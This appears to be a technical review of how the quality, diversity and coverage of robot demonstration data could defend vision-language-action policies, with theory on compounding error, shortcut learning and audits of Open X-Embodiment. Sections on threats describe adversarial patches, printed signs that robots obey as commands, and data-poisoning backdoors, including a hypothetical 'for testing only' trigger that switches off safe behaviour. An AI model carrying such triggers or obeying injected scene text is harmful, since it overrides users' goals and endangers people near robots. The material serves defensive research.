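# Improving robot training data as a defence: quality, diversity and semantic coverage

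## Robot training data and the threats it is meant to withstand

Many robots now learn their movements from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A person steers a robot arm through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's motion. A neural network then learns to produce similar motion from similar images. Researchers call this method imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. Each recorded example is a demonstration. A policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output robot movements.

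Because a policy copies its training examples, weaknesses in the examples can become weaknesses in its behaviour. One proposed defence is to improve the data early by removing faulty recordings, recording under more varied conditions, and including the situations that matter most for safety. This proposal is part of a wider shift across machine learning, which *Data-centric AI* (2023) describes as a move from redesigning models while the dataset stays mostly fixed to improving the data itself. In robotics, the defence has to deal with quite different problems, such as a lamp being moved, a pattern stuck on the table that confuses the camera, or a doctored recording slipped into the training set. Data that prepares a robot for the moved lamp may do nothing about the pattern or the doctored recording.

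### How a policy learns from demonstrations

A demonstration of the cup task is a time-ordered list with an observation and an action at every step. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the observation as one or more colour images plus, on some systems, the robot's state, such as its joint positions and gripper pose. The action is the command the expert gave at that moment, such as a small change in the gripper's position. The whole recording has one written instruction. At ten steps a second, a twenty-second demonstration contains 200 observation-action pairs.

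From these pairs the policy learns to predict the expert's action. Write π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l) for the probability that the policy assigns to action aₜ, given the observations up to step t and the instruction l. Training searches for the model parameters θ that minimise

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l) ]

where E is the average over the demonstrations in the dataset. For a model that chooses among a fixed set of movements, the logarithm is zero when the expert's action gets a probability of one, and it falls steeply as that probability approaches zero. The loss L is therefore large wherever the policy rates the expert's action as unlikely.

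This formula does not measure whether the cup reached the shelf. A demonstration in which the operator swerves and knocks the shelf counts toward the loss in the same way as a clean one, so the policy learns the swerve along with the grasp. The average also covers only recorded situations. In other situations the policy extrapolates, sometimes from a shortcut (an irrelevant cue that happens to predict the right action in the training data), and its small errors can compound as they move the robot into less familiar positions.

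Developers usually train a VLA in stages. The model first learns general visual concepts and language from image and text pairs on the internet. It then learns from large mixed collections of robot demonstrations. The best known, Open X-Embodiment, holds about one million demonstrations from 22 types of robot and 21 institutions, and the open-source model OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 of them. Finally, a laboratory adapts the model to its own robot with its own recordings, often by freezing most of the parameters and training a small set of added ones. Researchers disagree on where pre-training ends. Li, Yin and colleagues call everything after the internet stage fine-tuning, whereas Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, count training on the large robot mixtures as pre-training.

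The difference between fine-tuning and pre-training data matters for defence. Fine-tuning data for one robot is small enough for its users to inspect. A laboratory with 200 recordings of its own arm shelving cups can watch all of them in an afternoon. Pre-training data is vast and comes mostly from strangers. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that roboticists often cannot see all the data behind the pre-trained models they adopt. They also cannot easily replace it with their own, because each hour of real-robot recording needs hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Developers supplement these recordings with simulation, videos of people and demonstrations from handheld grippers, each of which differs from the real robot in its own way.

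### Quality, diversity and semantic coverage

Ye and colleagues describe the quality of robot data in terms of its validity, consistency, informativeness and relevance to the task. Software can check part of this by flagging sudden jumps in the motion, extreme values, or a recorded state that does not match the recorded action. Whether the operator chose a sensible way to carry a full cup is harder to check automatically.

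They use "diversity" to mean the spread of a dataset across tasks, objects, scenes, viewpoints, instructions, robots, behaviours and outcomes. This broad definition includes variation in both appearance and situation, but a dataset may vary a great deal in appearance and still show the robot only one situation. Semantic coverage is a narrower measure of how much of the range of meaningful situations the data contains, including their combinations. Four imaginary sets of recordings show how these properties can vary separately.

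| Recordings of the cup task | Quality | Diversity | Semantic coverage | Where trouble is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful operator, one white mug, one empty shelf, one camera position | High | Low | Low | A blue mug, or a camera that has shifted |
| Forty homes and twenty operators, but dropped cups count as successes and the images lag behind the motion | Low | High | Moderate | Erratic grasps, even in familiar rooms |
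| Forty homes and clean recordings, but always an empty cup, an empty shelf and the same instruction | High | High | Low | A full cup, a crowded shelf, "the cup beside the kettle" |
| One laboratory, with clean recordings of full and empty cups, crowded shelves and many instructions | High | Low | High | Any other room |

Covering every combination of conditions takes many more demonstrations than covering each condition separately. A task might involve ten kinds of cup, five shelf heights and four states of the shelf, from empty to full. Ten demonstrations can show each of these values at least once, but showing every combination takes 200. Varying the lighting or the wording of the instruction would increase that number further.

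Some combinations matter far more for defence than others. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of models that predict how a scene will change, uses the term "safety-relevant coverage" for whether the data includes the rare conditions a model needs to learn where safe operation ends. For the cup robot, these might include a tipping shelf or a child's hand at the shelf's edge. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that volume alone is not enough, and that datasets should include failures and dangerous events as well as successes. Current datasets mostly show experts succeeding. Recording failures and dangerous events may endanger people and robots, a trade-off that Sinha and colleagues consider largely unexplored. Plain behaviour cloning also imitates whatever it is given, so a recording of a spill adds useful coverage only if the training method treats the spill as something to avoid.

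### Three threats

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use "security" only for protection against intentional adversaries, while "safety" also covers innocent failures. A robot may overlook an obstacle by mistake, or because of an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker has optimised to mislead the model. The collision can be identical in both cases, but the causes and remedies differ.

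In natural distribution shift, conditions change without an adversary targeting the policy's weak points. For example, the owner buys glass cups, the afternoon sun reaches the shelf, or a cleaner nudges the camera. Better data can help most directly with this kind of shift. If the recordings span many cups, lights and camera positions, more of what the robot encounters at work resembles its training data, and accidental cues such as the colour of one wall stop predicting the right action. Ye and colleagues accordingly link diversity to robustness under shift. The benefit should weaken as conditions move further from the recordings.

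A test-time attack changes what the trained robot receives through its cameras, other sensors or instructions, without altering the training data. The access an attacker needs varies widely. In the scheme of Liu, Guo and colleagues, a black-box attacker can only speak to the robot, move objects around it or query its outputs, while a white-box attacker can also read the model's internal parameters. Li, Yin and colleagues describe the typical visual attack as a search for the image change, within a set size limit, that pushes the predicted action furthest from the correct one.

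Varied data may not protect against attack, mainly because an attacker searches for the worst conditions, while even a thousand recordings under different lamps sample ordinary ones. Variety could still help by removing shortcuts that an attacker would otherwise exploit. Developers can also add attacked images to the training set, a method known as adversarial training. Either measure should count as a defence only if it withstands an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the measure and searches again.

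Some test-time attacks need no optimisation. A robot can see a printed sign beside the shelf that reads "put cups on the floor" clearly and still fail, because it treats words in the scene as a command. Liu, Guo and colleagues see this as a problem of authority, since even a harmless sentence should not override the user's goal. Semantic coverage might help if the demonstrations included written text that the robot ought to ignore, but adding more kinds of cup would not.

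Poisoning happens before the robot is finished, so the adversary needs a way into the training pipeline, as a hired data collector, a contributor to a public dataset or a supplier of a pre-trained model. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Li, Yin and colleagues report that a small fraction of poisoned demonstrations can create a backdoor while leaving normal performance intact. The poison can also enter through something other than the robot data. Sinha and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a VLA that inherits a backdoor from its language model, so that the phrase "for testing only" switches off safe behaviour. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, in which one poisoned video generator produces many poisoned synthetic demonstrations for policies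 that were never exposed to the original attack.

Better data could counter poisoning if curators find and remove the bad examples, or if honest examples outweigh them. But curators check quality by looking for clumsy or inconsistent recordings, and a competent saboteur can supply smooth ones. Seeking diversity may even increase the risk, because recruiting hundreds of contributors brings in more people who could insert bad examples, as well as more homes. Provenance records tie each example to its source, collection conditions and later edits. *Towards Safe World Models* says that provenance alone does not stop an attack, but it makes suspicious behaviour traceable and lets a team quarantine the affected data or roll back a model.

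### Why data work counts as an early defence

When collecting data for the cup robot, a team decides which homes to visit, whom to hire and whether to record spills. During curation, it discards faulty recordings, adjusts the mixture of data and checks where all of it came from. During training, the team chooses the objective and which artificial changes to make to the images. At deployment, it tests the robot and limits what it may do, and from then on a runtime monitor can halt the arm. Sinha and colleagues call choices about training data "some of the earliest levers" on behaviour.

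Questions about training data arise early in a robot's development and again with every update. The review *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places dataset construction, pre-training and fine-tuning in a development stage, but lists retraining and continual learning under maintenance, after the robot has been deployed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues divide a backdoor attack into five phases. An attacker implants the behaviour in the data; it lies dormant through training and ordinary testing; a trigger activates it; it causes a wrong prediction or movement; and the system may then store the result as legitimate experience, which reinforces the backdoor. A curator who removes the poisoned recordings at the start prevents all the later phases, whereas a runtime monitor has to catch the bad movement each time it occurs, often within a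 fraction of a second.

Runtime defences also have drawbacks that better data avoids. According to Li, Yin and colleagues, monitors that use a large vision-language model to check a scene run about once per second, too slowly to prevent a fast collision. Geometric filters run about a hundred times faster, but they do not account for what objects are for and sometimes block good movements. A policy trained on better demonstrations needs no extra computation while the robot moves.

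*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) dismisses training-time alignment with curated datasets as costly and impractical for VLAs, because safety data from physical robots is expensive, retraining is slow, and fine-tuning can degrade control or overfit the model to particular robots and scenes. The paper is promoting its own runtime method, but its objection is reasonable for anyone who would have to retrain a large model, though weaker for a laboratory that must record fine-tuning demonstrations anyway and could record different ones. Few advocates of data work expect it to be enough on its own. Sinha and colleagues conclude that no training pipeline will cover every situation, and they treat runtime guardrails as a complementary layer.

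### How the 2026 surveys classify training-time defences

The VLA safety survey by Li, Yin and colleagues, from April 2026, devotes little space to data, even though data offers an early point of intervention. It sorts attacks and defences by whether they act during training or during use, and divides training-time defences into three families.

One family of methods shapes the signals the policy learns from. Its leading example, EvoVLA, rewards meaningful intermediate stages of a task so that superficial progress does not count as real progress. Another family builds safety into the optimisation. SafeVLA, for example, maximises the expected reward for completing tasks, subject to a limit on the expected cost of each kind of safety violation. The remaining family relies on human correction. In action preference optimisation, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The method marks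 the person's actions as desirable and the robot's preceding actions as undesirable, then adjusts the policy towards the person's actions.

The survey describes no defence that works mainly by changing the make-up of the demonstrations, such as which rooms, operators, or pairings of object and instruction they include. Its ten representative training-time methods consist mainly of reward design, constrained optimisation and human correction. The first family has "data" in its name, and a few entries deal partly with data. Pedagogical Alignment, a framework for educational robots, includes examples of safety interventions. Safe-Night VLA adds thermal and depth sensing and alters only the colour images during training, to reduce reliance on surface appearance. Hi-ORS discards the robot's own unsuccessful attempts before further training.

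Other surveys organise the field differently. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort more than 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI* by the capability under attack (perception, cognition, planning, action, and agents with memory and tools) and group defences into attack detection, safe training and robust inference. A dataset affects several of those capabilities at once, so work on its composition has no obvious place in this scheme. Liu, Chen and colleagues organise their survey by life cycle and list provenance first among the defences.

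Of the 61 defences in Liu, Guo and colleagues' survey, which runs to mid-August 2026, 12 address the model, data and supply-chain surface and 46 address the interface through which a model issues actions. One defence can count under several headings. The figure of 12 overstates the amount of work on data, because it includes model merging, the unlearning of unsafe behaviour, and two methods that find and erase a suspected trigger in the visual input. The mechanisms listed for the 12 include no auditing, cleaning or rebalancing of demonstrations. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that such counts measure researchers' attention, not the size of a risk.

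A division between research communities may partly explain this. Ye and colleagues discuss the composition of robot datasets at length, but mainly as a way to make robots more capable, while the security surveys start from known attacks and review defences against them. Little work connects the two, and basic questions remain open. Sinha and colleagues list pruning, modifying and adding synthetic data as ways to intervene on a dataset, but say it is unsettled which works best, or whether to intervene at all.

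### Three claims and how to measure them

The case for better data as a defence contains three claims: that it keeps a robot working under natural change, that it makes a trained robot harder to attack, and that it stops poisoned examples from affecting what the robot learns. Each needs its own experiment. Testing robustness to natural change requires conditions that were absent from training. Testing resistance to attack requires an attacker who optimises against the policy trained on the better data. Testing resistance to poisoning requires poisoned examples in the training set, and an otherwise identical clean set for comparison.

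The basic measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. It can overstate the robot's ability when the test resembles the training data too closely. Li, Yin and colleagues note that LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, reuses its training arrangements almost unchanged for testing, so scores above 90% often reflect memorisation.

To isolate the effect of a change, researchers compute the drop from clean conditions:

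performance drop = (clean success rate − success rate after the change) ÷ clean success rate

A relative drop in performance should be reported with the underlying success rates, because a robot with a smaller drop can still perform worse. For example, a robot that shelves 90 out of 100 cups in its usual room and 63 under a new lamp has a relative drop of 30%. Another that shelves 50 and then 45 has a drop of only 10%, but it shelves fewer cups in both conditions.

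The usual measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unsafe or incorrect behaviour the attacker wanted. If any failure counts as a successful attack, a policy that often fails without being attacked will score badly, so its failure rate without attacks has to serve as a baseline. Liu, Guo and colleagues also ask researchers to count corrupted plans separately from physical outcomes, since a robot may form a bad plan and be unable to carry it out. They want researchers to report any fall in attack success together with any loss in ordinary performance, because a robot that refuses every task would also be very hard to attack.

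Evaluating a robot for backdoors requires measuring both its success rate on ordinary trials and how often the trigger causes the attacker's intended behaviour. Suppose a robot shelves the cup in 95 of 100 ordinary trials but drops it on the floor in 90 of 100 trials with a red sticker in view. It would pass an evaluation without the sticker because its clean success rate is excellent.

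## What theory predicts about coverage and its limits

A robot can copy its teacher almost perfectly on the recorded images and still fail at the task, because its own movements determine what it sees next. Suppose the cup robot drifts a centimetre to the left. The next image shows the shelf from a position that isn't in the demonstrations, so the next action is slightly worse and the drift grows. Researchers call this compounding error. Coverage therefore matters even when the room is unchanged and nobody is attacking the robot.

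### How small mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard analysis, building on an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action in a situation drawn from the expert's own runs, and let a bad step cost at most 1. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps. In the worst case the policy never finds its way back, so one mistake can spoil up to T steps. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert, is at most

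T × ε × T = T²ε

For some tasks, the expected number of bad steps actually grows with the square of T. In the 200-step cup task, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a bound of 40 bad steps. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 0.2.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then controls the robot while a computer records the situations the robot gets into, and the expert supplies the right action for each one. The developers add these pairs to the dataset, retrain on the whole dataset, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε′ plus a constant, where ε′ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations visited during the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the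 total cost if the expert then takes over.

The value of u determines how much recovery demonstrations can help. If the expert can fix a crooked grasp in two or three steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the wrong action smashes the cup, the expert cannot repair it, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the original one.

Repeated access to an expert is expensive, so researchers have recently looked for cheaper ways to record recoveries. *RaC* (2025) argues that collecting ever more full expert runs yields mostly ideal movements and few failure states. In its protocol, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, steers it back to a familiar position, and then demonstrates the correct continuation. The recording ends there, because anything later would start from a situation the human helped create and the policy might not reach alone.

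### Later results on recovery data

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened the theoretical case for DAgger. Its results apply to behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss, the same kind of loss as L(θ) in the previous section. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model can represent the expert exactly, and one set of parameters serves every step, then the gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T, even without recovery data. Querying the expert interactively cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Human operators are rarely so consistent. Foster and colleagues showed that when the expert's actions vary, growth with T² can return, although it need not if mistakes are recoverable.

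Their guarantee also relies on matching the expert's action exactly, which is feasible when the policy chooses from a fixed list. A gripper's displacement is continuous, so a learner will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in this setting the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system is stable (the effect of a small push fades with time) and both expert and learner act smoothly and predictably. In the proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it is controlling. A correction that steadies one system destabilises the other, so small errors may multiply whichever correction the learner adopts.

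In stable systems, a different kind of policy can avoid the problem, but if the system may be unstable, no training algorithm can avoid it in the worst case using expert runs alone. The demonstrations themselves then have to change, which is the strongest theoretical argument for working on the data. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning limits the error if the expert's runs stabilise the system and spread widely enough around the usual path.

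*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get that spread without repeated rounds. The expert performs the task while a computer adds a small random push to each command. The robot executes the disturbed command, but the dataset stores the command the expert intended. Developers then train on a mixture of disturbed and ordinary runs. If the expert's behaviour and the system are smooth enough, the robot's deviation from the expert is at most proportional to T times its error on this mixture. The pushes need not explore every direction, because they move the robot furthest in the directions where its own errors would grow fastest.

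In simulated running robots, one round of collecting data this way worked about as well as DAgger. Recording the disturbed commands as the expert's choices failed badly. Useful coverage therefore pairs bad situations with good actions, and a filter that discards every shaky recording could remove it. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random pushes may not suit highly dexterous robots.

How a policy represents its actions also affects how errors compound. Many VLAs sort each movement into numbered bins so that a language-model architecture can predict it. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that the rounding error grows only polynomially with task length, provided the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth. More demonstrations do not remove this error.

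Other policies use action chunking, where the policy predicts and executes several movements before taking a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested common explanations for its benefit in simulation and on real robots. They found that reduced compounding of errors accounts for only part of the benefit. Chunked policies also learn to predict each action from images taken at different intervals before it, which has an effect similar to averaging several models. Experiments on data should therefore keep the chunk length fixed. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an improvement to the recordings when it came from the action format.

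### How fragmented data creates shortcuts

A policy can stay on course and still pick up the wrong object. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace some of these failures to the structure of the dataset. They treat each observation as the product of several factors of variation, aspects of the scene that can change independently. The task-relevant factors, u, include the object's position and the instruction. The irrelevant factors, v, include the camera's viewpoint and the background. The correct action y depends on u alone:

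p(y | u, v) = p(y | u)

A policy has learned a shortcut if its action also depends on v. It can learn one when u and v are statistically linked in the training data, for instance because one laboratory filmed only mugs, always from the left, and another filmed only bowls, always from the right.

Xing and colleagues measure this link with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a factor in bits. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a factor that never changes has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, I(u,v), is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Their normalised version is

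Ī(u,v) = 2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v))

It equals 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each completely determines the other.

Consider a dataset made of two equally large parts, one from each laboratory. Assume that u and v are independent within each part, and that the parts share no objects or viewpoints, an extreme case of fragmentation. Knowing the viewpoint is then enough to identify the laboratory, which narrows down the object. Identifying one of two equally likely laboratories takes 1 bit, and the viewpoint gives no further information about the object, so I(u,v) = 1 bit.

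The entropy of u is that same 1 bit plus the average uncertainty within the parts, or 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, where the subscripts refer to the two laboratories. The same holds for v. Adding the two entropies gives 2 + C/2, where C is the sum of all four within-part entropies. The normalised value is therefore

Ī(u,v) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

More variety within each laboratory raises C and lowers the result, but the mutual information itself stays at 1 bit as long as the laboratories share nothing. Viewpoint becomes a smaller part of a richer dataset and still reveals which laboratory the data came from.

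Overlap attacks the link directly. For each factor and each part, take the fraction of recordings whose value also appears in the other part, and call the sum of these four fractions K. It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 4. Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī(u,v) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

A small example shows the difference between the exact value and the bound. It has two viewpoints, A and B, with the same number of recordings from each.

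| Recordings | H(u) | H(v) | I(u,v) | Exact Ī | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always shows object 1, B always shows object 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As above, but half the recordings under each viewpoint show a shared object 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Objects 1, 2 and 3 appear equally often under both viewpoints | 1.58 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

In the middle row, half the recordings show object 3, which gives no information about the viewpoint. The other half show object 1 or 2, which identifies the viewpoint exactly. The average information is half a bit, so the value for the row is 2 × 0.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.4. Xing and colleagues tested a shared object of this kind on a real robot arm.

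Sharing objects between A and B matters more here than variety alone. Suppose the extra recordings showed object 3 only under A and a fourth object only under B. There would be more objects in the same number of recordings, but the normalised value would be 0.67 instead of 0.4.

### Balance, independence and ease of learning

The overlap bound requires that each shared value be equally common in both parts, a condition that Xing and colleagues do not list among their assumptions. For example, one laboratory might show object 1 in 90% of its recordings and use viewpoint A in 90%, while the other does each in only 10%, with object and viewpoint chosen independently within each laboratory. Every object and viewpoint appears in both laboratories, so K = 4 and the bound is 0, but the exact normalised value is 0.32. A few recordings of each missing combination would therefore make a dataset look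 connected while leaving much of the shortcut in place.

A bookshelf experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) involved a partial link of this kind. A real robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The two motions were equally common in the data, but each appeared more often with one background colour. A method called Cupid identified horizontal pulls against a white background as the demonstrations behind the failures. The dataset already had overlap, so the researchers could address the problem by changing the proportions, and the policy then succeeded in 84% of trials. A rival method that compared failed states with successful ones appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book instead.

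Added variety can even strengthen a link if it breaks the independence within each part. For example, if five of ten equally common tasks are filmed from viewpoint A and the other five from viewpoint B, the normalised value is 0.46. Giving every task its own viewpoint increases the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but it also raises the value to 1 because the viewpoint now identifies the task. Xing and colleagues observed the corresponding failure in simulation.

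The normalised value describes a dataset and doesn't show whether a particular model will exploit the link. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a model may rely on a background texture partly because it is easier to learn than an object's shape, even if the shape predicts the action better. Xing and colleagues suggest that distance affects how easily a factor is learned. In a simple linear model whose weights all start at zero, the first training update to each factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the action. Moving the two laboratories' viewpoints further apart increases this covariance, so the model learns the viewpoint sooner. Large neural networks may behave differently, and Xing and colleagues only hypothesise that the result extends to robot policies.

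Changing the training method, as well as the data, can discourage shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data helps only when it introduces the relevant variation, and proposes a change to training that needs no additional recordings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains the model's internal representation to predict what happens next while suppressing irrelevant visual factors. The mutual-information account gives no reason to expect better recordings to outperform these methods.

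### Why variety does not carry over to attacks

Mutual information is an average over the recorded combinations, and ε is an average over the expert's situations. An attacker is interested in the worst case. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, express the difference with two kinds of error for a classifier f, a model that assigns a label y to an input x:

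ordinary error = probability that f(x) ≠ y

robust error = probability that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one allowed alteration x′ of x

A classifier can have almost no ordinary error and a robust error near 100% if the harmful alterations are rare under normal conditions. Suppose one printed pattern in a million makes the cup robot drop its cup. A thousand recordings with randomly chosen patterns have about a 0.1% chance of including such a pattern, and ordinary testing will probably miss it too. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can use the model's errors to work out which changes to the pattern make its performance worse, instead of searching at random.

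A policy that has learned to ignore irrelevant factors, rather than use them as shortcuts, may still respond to a patch on the table. Recordings can show that a factor is irrelevant only across the values they contain, and an optimised patch usually looks like none of them. The patch may also disturb the image features that the policy needs to locate the cup.

Schmidt and colleagues calculated how much more training data robustness requires in a simple case. Each example is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. The class shifts every number slightly up or down, and random noise of size about d^(1/4) largely hides the shift. A classifier that adds up the evidence from all d numbers can reach 99% accuracy after training on a single example, because most of the noise cancels in the sum.

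An attacker can then alter each number by up to a small amount, δ. The attacker chooses every change to push the classifier toward the wrong answer, so the changes add up. With one training example, the classifier's weights are mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. The true signal outweighs the attack once n reaches roughly δ²√d, ignoring constants. For inputs of d = 10,000 numbers and a fixed δ, the number of examples needed grows by a factor on the order of 100. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, since any method needs at least about δ²√d / log d examples.

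The proof of this result uses a single alteration for each class that works against every algorithm trained on the same examples, so the result also covers a worst-case shift that nobody tailored to the classifier. In this simple case, enough ordinary examples still produce a robust classifier, with no attacked examples in training. However, those examples are further samples of the same two classes, and the theorem does not establish whether varied rooms or cups would have the same effect.

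The number of examples needed for robustness can depend heavily on the form of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to the nearer of the two values erases any alteration smaller than 1, and needs only one example. Rounding also greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, which are more like the images robot cameras produce.

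The image experiments used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the network classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, even though it had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy on ordinary images levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked ones did.

A later theoretical paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), argues that additional data can widen the gap between adversarially robust and standard models. This can happen even when the robust model improves, if the standard model improves faster. Developers therefore cannot assume that a larger dataset will narrow the gap.

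None of these results concerns a robot that acts repeatedly. Such a robot's mistakes can compound, so an attacker may need to cause only the first one. Recovery demonstrations might limit the damage from a brief disturbance, but a patch that stays in view can cause new mistakes at every step of the recovery.

Poisoning fits the shortcut account more closely, because a backdoor trigger is an irrelevant factor that an attacker has deliberately linked to an action. Honest recordings would weaken the link if they showed the trigger alongside normal behaviour, but a curator who does not know the trigger has no reason to record it. Whether a large number of honest recordings can dilute the poisoned ones is a separate question.

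### Predictions that experiments can test

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery data helps most on long tasks with reversible mistakes | Compare equally large datasets, with and without recoveries, at several task lengths | Equal gains on short and long tasks |
| Shared objects reduce shortcuts more than the same number of recordings of unshared objects | Add one or the other to two separate sets of recordings, then swap the viewpoints | No difference, or an advantage for unshared objects |
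| Viewpoints tied to particular tasks make shortcuts worse | Add viewpoints, either one per task or spread across all tasks | Equal performance on new pairings |
| Ordinary variety helps less against optimised attacks than against natural change | Test the same policies under both, with an attacker who adapts to each policy | Similar gains under both |
| Varied honest data leaves a backdoor in place if it never shows the trigger | Poison a narrow and a varied dataset at the same rate | A much weaker backdoor in the varied dataset |

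These predictions give the direction of an effect but not its size, because the theorems leave out constants that depend on the robot and the model. A laboratory therefore cannot use them to calculate how many recoveries or shared objects to record.

The shortcut account is also easier to test on small, purpose-built datasets than on large collections such as Open X-Embodiment. Researchers who choose the objects and viewpoints themselves can calculate the mutual information exactly. In large collections, most recordings have no labels for object position or grasp type. Xing and colleagues could not measure the diversity of such task-relevant factors precisely, and they analysed existing datasets mainly through visual features.

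## Audits of existing robot datasets and trials of cleaning them

Open X-Embodiment combines recordings that many laboratories made separately, each with its own robots, rooms and tasks. The mutual-information account predicts shortcuts in such collections. Auditors have examined the images, instructions and motion signals in these collections. Other researchers have removed or reweighted recordings and tested whether the trained policies improve.

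### Narrow clusters in Open X-Embodiment

Xing and colleagues analysed 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment that developers had already selected for quality and used to train several VLAs. They used only the first image from each demonstration, because later frames usually change little. Two pre-trained vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, converted each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. Images with similar content have embeddings that lie close together. Another model, CLIP, did the same for the instructions.

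They then scored the diversity of each part D:

diversity(D) = 1 / E[ exp(−t‖a − b‖²) ]

a and b are the embeddings of two demonstrations drawn at random from D, scaled to length one, and E is the average over such pairs. The setting t determines how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. If all the images were identical, the score would be 1. At t = 20, the value used in the main comparison, a pair at a squared distance of 0.1 counts as about 0.14 in the average, while a pair at 0.5 counts as only 0.00005. The score therefore depends mostly on how common near-duplicates are.

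Disparity uses the same calculation on pairs from different parts. It is high when demonstrations from one part rarely resemble those from another.

Every part was much less diverse than the standard image and image-text datasets that Xing and colleagues used for comparison. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the formula magnifies differences in distance, so the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the ratios between their scores. If every pair in one dataset lay at a squared distance of 0.5 and every pair in another at 1, their scores would differ by a factor of about 22,000.

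The image datasets intermingled on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, while the robot datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap, and some split into several clusters. The distances between robot datasets fell within a narrow range. They are never very different because nearly all the recordings show indoor tabletops, but each laboratory's setup is distinctive enough that they are rarely very similar.

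More than a million episodes can cover so little because a laboratory usually records its five-thousandth demonstration with the same robot, table and camera as its first, and often works from a fixed list of skills. Each new episode adds another example of a movement but hardly any new surroundings.

Instructions also rarely recurred across parts, but their embeddings were closer together than the image embeddings, because many laboratories record similar skills, such as picking and placing. A model can therefore tell the parts apart more easily by their scenes than by their instructions. Xing and colleagues observed a failure consistent with this in simulation. They told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

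### Checking ten thousand hours for recording faults

Ye and colleagues looked for problems that embeddings of opening images cannot reveal, such as a faulty motion sensor, in selected data from six families of robot datasets, including AgiBot World and RoboMIND. They converted 972,324 episodes (10,207.57 hours) from simulated and physical robots to a common format and ran four main checks on every frame.

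| Check | Condition for flagging a frame | Hours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Motion jumps | Speed or acceleration far above the usual range | 27.24 |
| Arm geometry | Gripper pose calculated from the joint angles differs from the recorded pose by more than 1 cm or 2° | 92.52 |
| Extreme values | A reading far outside the usual range | 8.31 |
| Command against motion | Fewer than half of the moving joints travel in the commanded direction | 8.83 |
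| All checks combined, without double counting | Any of the above, or a basic validity error | 135.12 |

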